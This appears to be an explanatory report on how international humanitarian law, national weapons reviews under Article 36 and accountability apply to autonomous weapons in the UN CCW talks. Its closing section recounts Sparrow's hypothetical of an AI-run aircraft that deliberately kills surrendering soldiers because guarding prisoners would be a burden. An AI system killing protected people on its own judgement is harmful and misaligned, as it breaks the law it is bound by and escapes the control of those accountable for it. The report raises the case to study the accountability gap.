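# International humanitarian law, weapons reviews and accountability in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

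## The rules on attack, and the dispute over whether machines can be used within them

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing so. Some have been in service for decades, such as the guns navies use to shoot down incoming missiles and, on some readings of the definition, landmines. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss what the law requires of people who use such weapons and whether it needs new rules.

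The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in five annexed protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers, and the parties can add another. After a UN human rights rapporteur raised the subject of autonomous weapons in 2013, Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, pressed governments to move it to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, as Kane recalls in a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2018). In that committee, sixteen countries backed taking it up under the CCW.

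The parties agreed a mandate that year. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of states. Any party may attend, and non-parties, international organisations and campaign groups may sit in. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single state can block a report by objecting. In 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group could not agree on how to describe its deliberations, and the chair issued a summary instead. The GGE can make recommendations but not law. The full meeting of the parties, or the Review Conference they hold every five years or so, decides whether to negotiate, also by consensus.

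The rules in dispute are older than the talks. Their modern form is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. Russia and China are parties, but the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. Much the same rules bind those states as customary law, which grows from general practice and applies whether or not a government has signed a treaty. The two sets of rules are not identical, however. For example, the protocol requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that the law contained any such presumption until it was revised in July 2023.

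### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 sets out distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 also protects fighters who have surrendered or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature, while a hotel qualifies by its use only while troops are sleeping in it. Where doubt remains, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not serving military ones (Article 52).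 Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack not directed at a specific military objective and any use of a weapon that cannot be directed at one.

A hypothetical case shows how autonomy can cause a problem. A commander releases a weapon to spend two hours searching ten kilometres of road for military vehicles. It strikes anything that matches its target profile, a stored pattern of shape, heat or movement. The profile includes a model of bus that the enemy has been using to carry troops. When the weapon is released, one such bus is full of soldiers. An hour later the soldiers get off and the driver returns to an ordinary route. Half an hour after that, the weapon finds the bus and destroys it.

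The weapon did not malfunction. Its sensors matched the very vehicle the commander had in mind, but that vehicle had stopped being a military objective thirty minutes earlier. Under Article 52, whether something is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike, and the only human judgement came at the release. So the commander had to judge in advance whether everything likely to match the profile, on that road and during those two hours, would still be a military objective when the weapon reached it. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a standard that lawyers call the Rendulic rule, after a defendant in one of the Nuremberg trials. If the enemy had closed the road to civilians for the day, the strike may have been an honest mistake. But if the commander knew that buses had been switching between the two uses all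 week, it is hard to say that anyone directed the weapon at a military objective.

Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The people who plan or launch the attack must forecast both the harm and the advantage, and there is no common measure for comparing a destroyed vehicle with a dead bystander. If the bus is still full of soldiers at minute forty, the civilian harm on an empty stretch of road is the driver. Beside a market it may be dozens of people, for the same military advantage, and the commander had to account for both possibilities when releasing the weapon. Once the soldiers have left, there is nothing to weigh, because the rule tolerates only harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective, and the bus is no longer one. Much of the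 later dispute is about that last point.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and hold back if the harm looks excessive. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. After launch, the attacker must still cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. The treaty does not specify to whom this must become apparent, a question that hardly arises when a pilot is in the cockpit. In the bus case, if nobody is watching a video feed when the soldiers get off, the change does not become apparent to anyone. The useful precautions were those available earlier: a twenty-minute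 limit on the search, a target profile that excluded buses, and an observer able to call the weapon off.

### The opening dispute

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, published *Losing Humanity* and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Its lawyers argued that distinction depends on reading people's intentions, above all in wars where fighters wear no uniform. They imagined a frightened mother chasing two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human would understand the fear and the game; a machine might register one person running towards it and two more carrying guns. Proportionality, they held, calls for case-by-case judgement that nobody could program ahead of time. (They also doubted that anyone could fairly answer for the machine's errors, the claim now called the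 accountability gap.)

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took up these doubts in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked for less, a moratorium in each country while states worked out a framework. Heyns granted that a robot would not kill out of panic or revenge, but said it might lack common sense and a grasp of the wider situation and of why people act as they do.

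Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, had replied to Human Rights Watch within months. He objected that its lawyers had conflated whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. An autonomous weapon that could not tell a soldier from a farmer, he argued, could still be lawful against tanks in remote desert or warships far from the shipping lanes. On proportionality, he suggested that commanders could set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance, building on the estimates that US forces already made before a strike.

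Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, added in 2014 that IHL is addressed to human beings. Since a machine has no duties to breach, he asked whether the people who plan and decide on an attack can limit its place, time and type of target tightly enough to keep it lawful. Sassòli had more doubts than Schmitt about proportionality. The military advantage of destroying a given target changes with both sides' plans and the course of the fighting, so a machine applying the rule would need constant updating.

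The doubters' claim was about technology, and such claims can become outdated. Their argument would also make bombs unlawful, since a bomb cannot tell a civilian from a soldier either, and nobody accepts that conclusion. Wood (2026) makes this second point at length in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*. Wood credits Heyns with distinguishing the weapon from its use, and complains that critics soon blurred the two again.

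The reply also has a weakness, because Schmitt's examples are remote desert and open sea, where there are hardly any civilians and distinction is easy for any weapon. They show that lawful uses exist, but not how far they extend. If the weapon is used in a town, saying that the law binds the commander still leaves open how much the commander must know. In the bus case, the outcome depends entirely on the limits on time, place and target, and the two-hour limit was too long.

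Current practice mostly stays within such limits. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, first issued this position paper in late 2025. The ICRC also sees those limits loosening, with AI entering targeting, work on swarms, and loitering munitions that can hunt a wider range of targets.

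### Switzerland and the United States

Switzerland brought the argument from lawful use into the GGE's first session, in a 2017 working paper on a "compliance-based" approach. It proposed to count a weapon as autonomous if it can carry out tasks governed by IHL, wholly or partly in place of a human, and then to ask what human control each task requires for the result to be lawful. This definition covers a great many systems, most of them unobjectionable, and shifts the argument to the conditions of use.

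Judging autonomous weapons by whether they can comply with IHL can also support restricting them. Switzerland found it hard to conceive of a weapon that, with the technology of the day, could reliably comply with all of IHL without human control over targeting. Its later positions are similar. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably predict, and Switzerland (2024), in a submission to the UN, supported a "two-tier" instrument that would prohibit some systems and regulate the others.

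The United States reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same rules. In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), it drew on existing military practice to argue that autonomy could spare civilians. The benefits, which it listed again in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), included better estimates of a strike's likely effects, more precise identification and engagement of targets, and less need for troops to fire back at once in self-defence.

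The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) set out the legal argument that the duties fall on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. It sorted the uses of autonomy into three kinds by what the operator knows. In the first, the operator has already picked the target, such as an enemy air-defence battery, and fires a missile that homes in on it by comparing radar emissions with an on-board library. Autonomy there only improves accuracy, and the law applies much as it would to a "dumb" weapon. In the second, a sensor informs a human's choice of target, as when a radar traces incoming shells back to the gun. How far to trust the sensor depends on its rate of false positives, the other information available and the urgency of the decision. In the third, the operator switches on a weapon, such as a system that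 shoots down rockets fired at a vehicle, to engage targets that nobody has yet seen.

Searching for the bus means looking for unseen targets. The United States compares this kind of attack to laying anti-tank mines, which armies may lawfully do with no particular tank in mind. In its view, the commander satisfies distinction by intending to hit military objectives and using a weapon reliable enough to do so. The commander satisfies proportionality by judging that activating the weapon does not pose an excessive risk of civilian casualties. Precautions might include warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. The United States also argues that using the weapon might itself be a precaution the commander ought to take, if it discriminates better than a minefield or an artillery barrage.

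This scheme is workable for shooting down rockets, because a rocket in flight does not go back to civilian use, but it suits the bus badly. The American officials use "reliability" to mean that a weapon consistently engages the right kind of thing. A weapon could match buses to its profile without error and still have destroyed this one. The United States has nonetheless held to its view of the law, and in 2024 it told the UN that IHL "already provides the applicable framework".

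### The ICRC's stricter reading

The ICRC relies on the same articles but disagrees with the United States, partly over the meaning of "attack", which matters because most of the duties apply to attacks. In its paper, the United States suggests that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. The ICRC considers each engagement of a person or object an attack that begins at activation, because humans cannot exercise judgement after that point.

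The ICRC and the United States are closer on timing than they appear, because the United States would also have the commander weigh the risk at activation. But they differ widely on what the commander must establish at that moment. The ICRC requires the commander to establish that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The United States, at least for proportionality, asks that the overall risk not be excessive. Some in the talks would go further than either. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) noted in its summary of discussions a view that human judgement must come close in time to the attack to be meaningful, which would rule out the two-hour search.

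The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and says activating such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". It has in mind machine-learning systems whose functioning changes after activation, and swarms whose collective behaviour nobody designed. The principle is not very controversial, since the GGE had agreed by 2019 that states must not use inherently indiscriminate weapons. The difficulty is deciding how predictable a weapon must be, because every weapon has an error rate and the ICRC gives no figure for "sufficiently" predictable.

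The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier putting down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may look alike to a sensor. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A wounded fighter may lie still or thrash about in pain, and can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Using large numbers of weapons that recognise none of these differences could amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC, like Washington, cites landmines as a precedent, but draws the opposite conclusion. States restricted mines in 1980 and 1996, but most found that this was not enough for mines set off by a person, and banned those in 1997.

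Wood disputes nearly all of this. Article 41 protects a fighter who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so Wood argues that the fighter must make the signal clear and a machine need only recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. The duty to spare helpless soldiers depends on what the attacker could reasonably know, so a pilot strafing a trench is not required to spot which of the soldiers below are already helpless. Where fighters wear no uniform, a cautious program could treat everyone as a civilian until they aim a weapon at friendly troops or protected people. Wood accepts that such a program would miss lookouts and bomb-layers.

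These arguments are strong as readings of the treaty. The evidence about machines is thinner, since Wood relies on 2015 reports about South Korean sentry guns to show that machines can recognise surrender. Wood also partly concedes the point on quarter, accepting that any autonomous weapon arguably needs at least a minimal means of recognising the helpless, or must be used in a way that prevents the question from arising, such as for a single strike.

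Among objects, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons target only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status seldom changes between activation and strike. A requisitioned truck, or a hotel with troops in it, is military only while it is used that way. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has returned to civilian service to support a clause the ICRC wanted in the GGE's text.

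### Foreseeable mistakes

The two sides disagree most about errors that the commander can foresee. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon that targets a certain type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could well trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, whatever the military advantage. Wood considers a very similar case, anti-tank weapons that identify vehicles by sound or vibration in an area with heavy construction machinery, and concludes that the attack may be lawful if the enemy armour is important enough, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians is proportionate. They differ because the ICRC treats the expected error as a matter of distinction, which allows no trade-off, while Wood treats it as a matter of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage.

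Wood's main illustration is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside and a military value that would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, because the commander would direct either one at the headquarters with the same intention, and the drone would kill fewer people.

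The comparison is persuasive because the people are inside a headquarters. The building is a military objective, so deaths inside it can seem incidental to attacking it. On the ICRC's definition, even this argument fails, because each person the drone engages, including the cleaner, is the object of a separate attack. On an open road, the argument fails whichever definition is used. The bus passengers are not near a military objective, so harm to them can't be incidental to attacking one.

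One could try to justify the strike by treating the whole two-hour search as a single attack on enemy transport. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts that some strikes can be assessed together, for instance when loitering weapons target the radars of one air-defence system, but insists that an attack remain a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, a longer and wider search would justify more civilian deaths. Wood's position seems stronger for a weapon released against one defined objective, and the ICRC's for a weapon that roams.

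The dispute over how much fighting counts as one attack is older than autonomous weapons, and it seems to be typical. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found in studies from 2024 and 2025 that many disagreements about IHL and autonomous weapons are long-standing differences over IHL that the weapons amplify. They responded by working from cases. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, which UNIDIR first announced as a field manual, describe situations in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons, with questions about the law and deliberately no answers. There are 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, set on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. Delegates could work through some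 of them at four workshops during the GGE's last session, from 31 August 2026. Persi Paoli and colleagues also intend them for military planners, for training legal advisers, and for officials who carry out national weapons reviews of the kind that Article 36 of the protocol requires.

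## National weapons reviews as the proposed safeguard, from 2017

Natalia Jevglevskaja recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* (2024) that delegates hardly mentioned weapons reviews when the talks began in 2014. A weapons review is a state's own legal assessment of a new weapon before its forces use it. By the time the GGE first met in 2017, some governments were presenting reviews as the way to keep unlawful autonomous weapons off the battlefield. The idea had obvious appeal for opponents of a new treaty, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the protocol's parties to conduct reviews.

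### What Article 36 requires

Article 36, a single sentence, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters defined none of the key terms. Russell Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, examines the resulting disagreements in the article *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

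On Buchan's reading, a state must review a weapon as soon as it begins studying it, though a light review is enough until development begins, when a fuller one is required. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or the seller's review. A state adopting a weapon must review it one last time before it enters service, but this review can be short if the earlier ones were thorough.

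For this purpose, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, including the parts it needs to do so, such as a missile's targeting sensor. Buchan therefore counts all of Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system, from the software that classifies incoming rockets to the interceptor that destroys them. "Means" is a wider term that also covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli AI systems that suggest people and buildings as targets for human analysts to vet, but not software that maps terrain. A "method" is a general way of using a weapon, such as attacking with swarms of drones, rather than one unit's tactics in a particular operation. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether a targeting aid is reviewed could depend on how the United States classifies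 it.

The reviewer then asks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans the weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve gas. If not, the reviewer applies the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that do widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment, or that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Human rights law may matter too, since Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

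Lawyers disagree about whether weapons reviews should apply the Martens clause, a passage found in treaties since 1899. It extends the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" to people whom no specific rule protects. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a 2021 factsheet, recommends considering both where no rule exists. Buchan finds too little state practice to make them an independent test, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The disagreement matters because a reviewer who could apply the clause directly might reject a weapon that kills people without human control even if it broke no other rule.

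The phrase "some or all circumstances" means that a review can lead to a ban or restrictions as well as plain approval. If every normal use would be unlawful, the state may not field the weapon. If only some uses would be unlawful, the reviewer must identify them and restrict the weapon accordingly. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in the rain. The reviewer could approve it for use only in the first setting, and the armed forces could write that limit into the rules of engagement. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so they need not anticipate every possible misuse.

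Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, pointed out that there are also no agreed standards for conducting them. The ICRC infers that each party needs at least a permanent procedure that is compulsory for all arms development and procurement. Buchan thinks that a temporary committee or a single official would suffice, and in principle even a commander in the field. However, he doubts that commanders have the technical knowledge to review AI.

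### States outside the protocol

The duty binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Israel, only if it has another source. One possible source is customary law, which requires both that states follow a practice and that they believe the law demands it. As evidence of a customary duty, Buchan cites the protocol's many parties and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small exploding projectiles. But most of the protocol's parties do not seem to conduct reviews. The practice of non-parties carries particular weight, and the only two that Buchan can name as conducting reviews do not accept that Article 36 is custom. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but does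 not call them a duty.

However, opinion is divided on whether customary law requires weapons reviews. The University of Copenhagen's *Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons systems in Danish weapons reviews* treats them as a requirement of both customary law and Article 36. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as custom. But they find that other commitments, including the promise to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war, imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. That promise is in Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which bind every state, and the ICRC also relies on it.

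This second route seems stronger, because a government can hardly ensure that its troops respect the rules on attack if it gives them a weapon whose behaviour it has never checked. But the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, as Buchan says. It requires a check against IHL alone, and only before the weapon goes into service, while Article 36 requires parties to begin the review when they are still studying the weapon and to consider the rest of international law.

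### From the working papers to the 2023 report

In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper that described the weapons review process in depth and identified likely difficulties. The two states defined what reviews should cover broadly enough to include a sensor that forms a critical part of a missile system, but they counted only the structural use of a weapon as a "method", which excluded tactics.

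In 2018, Argentina submitted a paper on countries' unequal capacity to review weapons. It distinguished national procedures by whether they cover the study, development, acquisition or adoption of weapons. It argued that procedures built around acquisition, which importing countries mostly use, lack the scientific and technical elements of a robust review. Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) proposed a compendium of good practice for buyers, as a step towards more uniform procedures. Its questions to governments included whether their reviewers' decisions were binding, whether they tested imported weapons themselves, and whether they had ever rejected one.

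Australia described its review process in 2018. In a companion paper in 2019, it placed the review within a "system of control", a series of checks running from a weapon's design to its use. Opinio Juris' *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) presents this as an attempt to connect broad principles with standards that engineers can measure. SafeGround's campaign report *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) says Australia's government considered a ban premature.

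Many states supported reviews but opposed new binding rules. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has sat in the GGE on academic and government delegations, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (March 2024) that the states keenest on reviews were at first firmly against such rules. If existing law is adequate, states need only apply it, and a review is how a government applies it to a particular weapon. Reviews also leave the decision, and the evidence behind it, under national control. The Netherlands (2019) told the GGE that "the existing legal framework suffices" for weapons under meaningful human control, while asking more states to conduct reviews and to be more open about the results. Argentina said that better reviews would complement any outcome, including a treaty.

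Supporters of a ban distrusted the proposal partly because of who was making it. They also objected on principle. *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), by Elizabeth Minor of the group Article 36, argues that autonomous weapons would change how much control people have over the use of force everywhere, so the decision about them should not rest with the governments that want to acquire them. Mines Action Canada told the CCW that reviews are useful only after states have settled whether a weapon is morally acceptable. The precedents that the ICRC often cites support this view. States prohibited exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s before either was in wide use, which no single country's review could have achieved.

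Both camps could still agree that reviews were worth doing. The GGE adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed them at their 2019 meeting. The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. Principle (e) closely follows the wording of Article 36 but opens with "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", which allowed the United States to accept it without conceding that any such duty exists outside the protocol. The principle refers to new weapons generally, which Liivoja attributes partly to drafting convenience and partly to a fear of seeming to acknowledge or legitimise autonomous weapons.

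The GGE's 2023 report was more specific. Its paragraph on reviews names autonomous weapons and lists what reviewers should consider, including technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of target. It also suggests, only tentatively, that exchanging best practices could improve reviews. Liivoja regards the paragraph as progress because it addresses the quality of reviews, whatever their legal basis.

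In other respects the later wording is weaker. Principle (e) calls for a "determination", while the 2023 paragraph says reviews "must seek to assess" legality, taking existing capacities into account. The question is different as well. Under Principle (e), reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Under the 2023 text, they ask whether the weapon is "capable of being used in conformity" with the law. Nearly every weapon is capable of that somewhere, as Schmitt's examples showed. A reviewer who stopped there would approve the weapon without saying where it must not go, which for an autonomous weapon is most of the work. (The protocol's parties remain bound by Article 36 in any case.)

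### The same test score on two roads

Reviewers of a rifle mostly consider what its bullets do to the body, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that decision, so reviewers also need to know how well it finds targets. They can't determine this from test results alone.

Suppose that in trials a weapon detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a road near a town, it encounters 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. It flags about 9.5 of the military vehicles and 9.9 of the 990 civilian ones, so about half of its targets are civilian. On a supply route that the enemy has closed to most traffic, it encounters 100 vehicles, of which 90 are military. There it flags about 85.5 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so about one target in 850 is civilian.

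The weapon and its test scores are identical in both places. If p is the share of passing vehicles that are military, the civilian share of the weapon's targets is

0.01 × (1 − p) ÷ [0.95 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)].

Trials can supply the 0.95 and the 0.01, but not p, the share of vehicles that are military, which depends on the road, the hour and the enemy. A reviewer could still use the formula to set a condition for using the weapon. For example, if no more than one target in twenty is to be a civilian vehicle, at least one vehicle in six on the road must be military. But the law contains no such figure, and a commander would have to know what was on the road to comply with the condition.

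Better software would help, but for the weapon to be as discriminating near the town as it is on the supply route, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 89,000. By a common statistical rule of thumb, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require a trial of about 270,000 civilian vehicles, in conditions like those near the town, without one false alarm.

Reviewers who agreed on every number could still disagree about the law. Using this weapon near the town is an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's strict view of foreseeable errors, but under Wood's view it might be lawful if the military targets were important enough. McKee and Colclough explain that American reviewers first ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a banned category. This weapon would probably pass all three tests,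 given its record on the supply route, and reviewers would consider the town only afterwards, when they considered restrictions on the weapon's use.

The scores also do not reflect changes in a target's status. In a trial, the strike on the bus that had returned to civilian service would have counted as a success.

Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel and legal scholar, has proposed a method for such reviews. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), an earlier post he wrote with Lauren Sanders, identified the lack of standard methods as a main weakness of reviews. *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Brill Nijhoff) proposes identifying what a weapon does autonomously and reviewing it against the targeting rules that apply to that function, as well as the law on weapons. This might add little to an ordinary review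 of a missile that homes in on a target its operator has chosen, but the review of a weapon that searches a road would also cover the rules on distinction and precautions. Buchan leaves more of these judgements to the commander, but agrees that a reviewer must attach conditions where a weapon makes the rules harder to follow.

Either method depends on evidence that may be hard to obtain. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a modern AI system behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly due to luck. The system's training data may not resemble the place where it is used. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. If engineers cannot satisfy the reviewer on these points, Buchan would limit the weapon to defensive tasks or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those measures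 proved impossible or inadequate, the state could not field the weapon.

### When the software changes

A review examines one version of a weapon, but the software usually changes afterwards. The ICRC considers that Article 36 also covers weapons that a state modifies after the first review, but states and scholars differ on which changes require a new review. According to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Article 36 Reviews* (2020), Dutch reviewers look at modifications that "alter the effect on the target". This test works well for a new warhead but, read literally, would miss an update that changed which vehicles the weapon selected without changing the explosion.

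Buchan argues that a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but modifying a program that defends a state's own computer networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks is. Buchan rejects the view, found in Australia's 2024 guide to reviews, that review should continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life. The GGE's 2023 report is closer to Australia's position on the underlying duty, since states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the life cycle, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes.

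A test of material change suits updates that engineers install on a known date. It is less useful for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, because many small adjustments could add up to a material change without any one prompting a review. A reviewer could forbid learning in the field and approve only a frozen version, or set limits in advance beyond which the weapon must return for testing. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) looks for such limits in the experience of reviewing cyber weapons, which also evolve.

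Weapons reviews are harder to sustain in war, when software may have to change quickly. McKee and Colclough report that lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The obvious response would be to retrain the software, perhaps within hours. Under US Army rules, when soldiers substantially change a system's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough argue that this office could not keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine. They suggest letting legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or reviewing a base system centrally and leaving modifications to regional commands. They also suggest a fast-track board, with AI helping to sort the cases.

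The lawyers nearest the fighting would have the time but might lack the expertise. Suppose that retraining restores the 95% detection rate but also makes the software mistake some lorries carrying tyres for military vehicles, raising the share of civilian vehicles it flags from 1% to 3%. Near the town, it would flag about 30 civilian vehicles for every 9.5 military ones, so about three-quarters of its targets would be civilian. An update described as a fix for tyres could easily be mistaken for routine maintenance.

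### Few reviews and no common limit

The most frequent complaint is that hardly any countries conduct reviews. Buchan's 2026 article puts the number known to do so at fewer than 20, but that figure dates from 2019 and there seems to be no newer count. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the procedures of nine countries in 2017, all in Europe except the United States and New Zealand. The total may well have grown. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures during the years of the GGE and that France has issued instructions for reviewers. Even so, a 2024 expert report called the practice "far from universal" in a summary reprinted by a law blog, barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024).

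A low number of reviewing states would matter less if every state that builds autonomous weapons reviewed them properly. But states also buy weapons from one another, and Argentina was concerned that a buyer without its own laboratories has little to rely on except the seller's data. Governments also keep nearly all reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are rigorous. The Netherlands discloses more than most states. When its defence ministry buys a weapon with autonomous functions, it tells parliament what the review found about human control. Dutch diplomats have suggested that states too cautious to publish their results could share them with each other in confidence.

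Even if reviews were more open, states would still read the law differently. Two honest reviewers could both publish their reasons and reach opposite conclusions about the road near the town. Minor therefore argues that national reviews cannot replace an international agreement, since the most permissive reading would let the weapon into use. Article 36's *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017), a later paper from the same group, gave reviews a more positive role. It proposed that states first adopt a new legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, then use national reviews as one way to implement it.

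Liivoja argues that states never had to choose between new law and reviews. If they banned unpredictable weapons, somebody would still have to examine each weapon and decide whether it was predictable, and a treaty would change very little without effective national reviews. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses reviews altogether, but it does not meet Minor's objection, because a review can enforce a common limit only after states have agreed on one. When states drafted a text in 2026, they disagreed about how much it should require of reviewers.

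Meanwhile, some governments have tried to improve reviews by comparing their practices. Australia's defence force convened a first expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023. Researchers had searched states' submissions to the GGE for common themes, such as reviewers' independence and the modifications that call for another review, and had identified 18 points for discussion. The participants refined these into a list of good practices, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. A second meeting in Sydney, in April 2024, also covered the security of autonomous weapons and the role of industry. At a third, in Geneva in March 2025, officials again presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

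Sharing of this kind is voluntary, and those who take part tend to support it already. Experts from eight states attended the 2024 meeting: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The organisers described them as "like-minded", and neither Russia nor China attended.

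## Who answers for an unlawful strike: the accountability gap and the states' papers to 2023

A weapon can pass an honest review and later kill people it should have spared. When a soldier kills such people, investigators start with the soldier. Critics argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because investigators may find nobody to charge when the weapon does the killing.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow then asks who could be tried for the killings. If the programmers warned buyers that the machine might choose badly, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The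 officer who sent the aircraft influenced its choice but did not control it. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but too immature to bear the blame. Sparrow concludes that using such machines would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody be answerable for each death.

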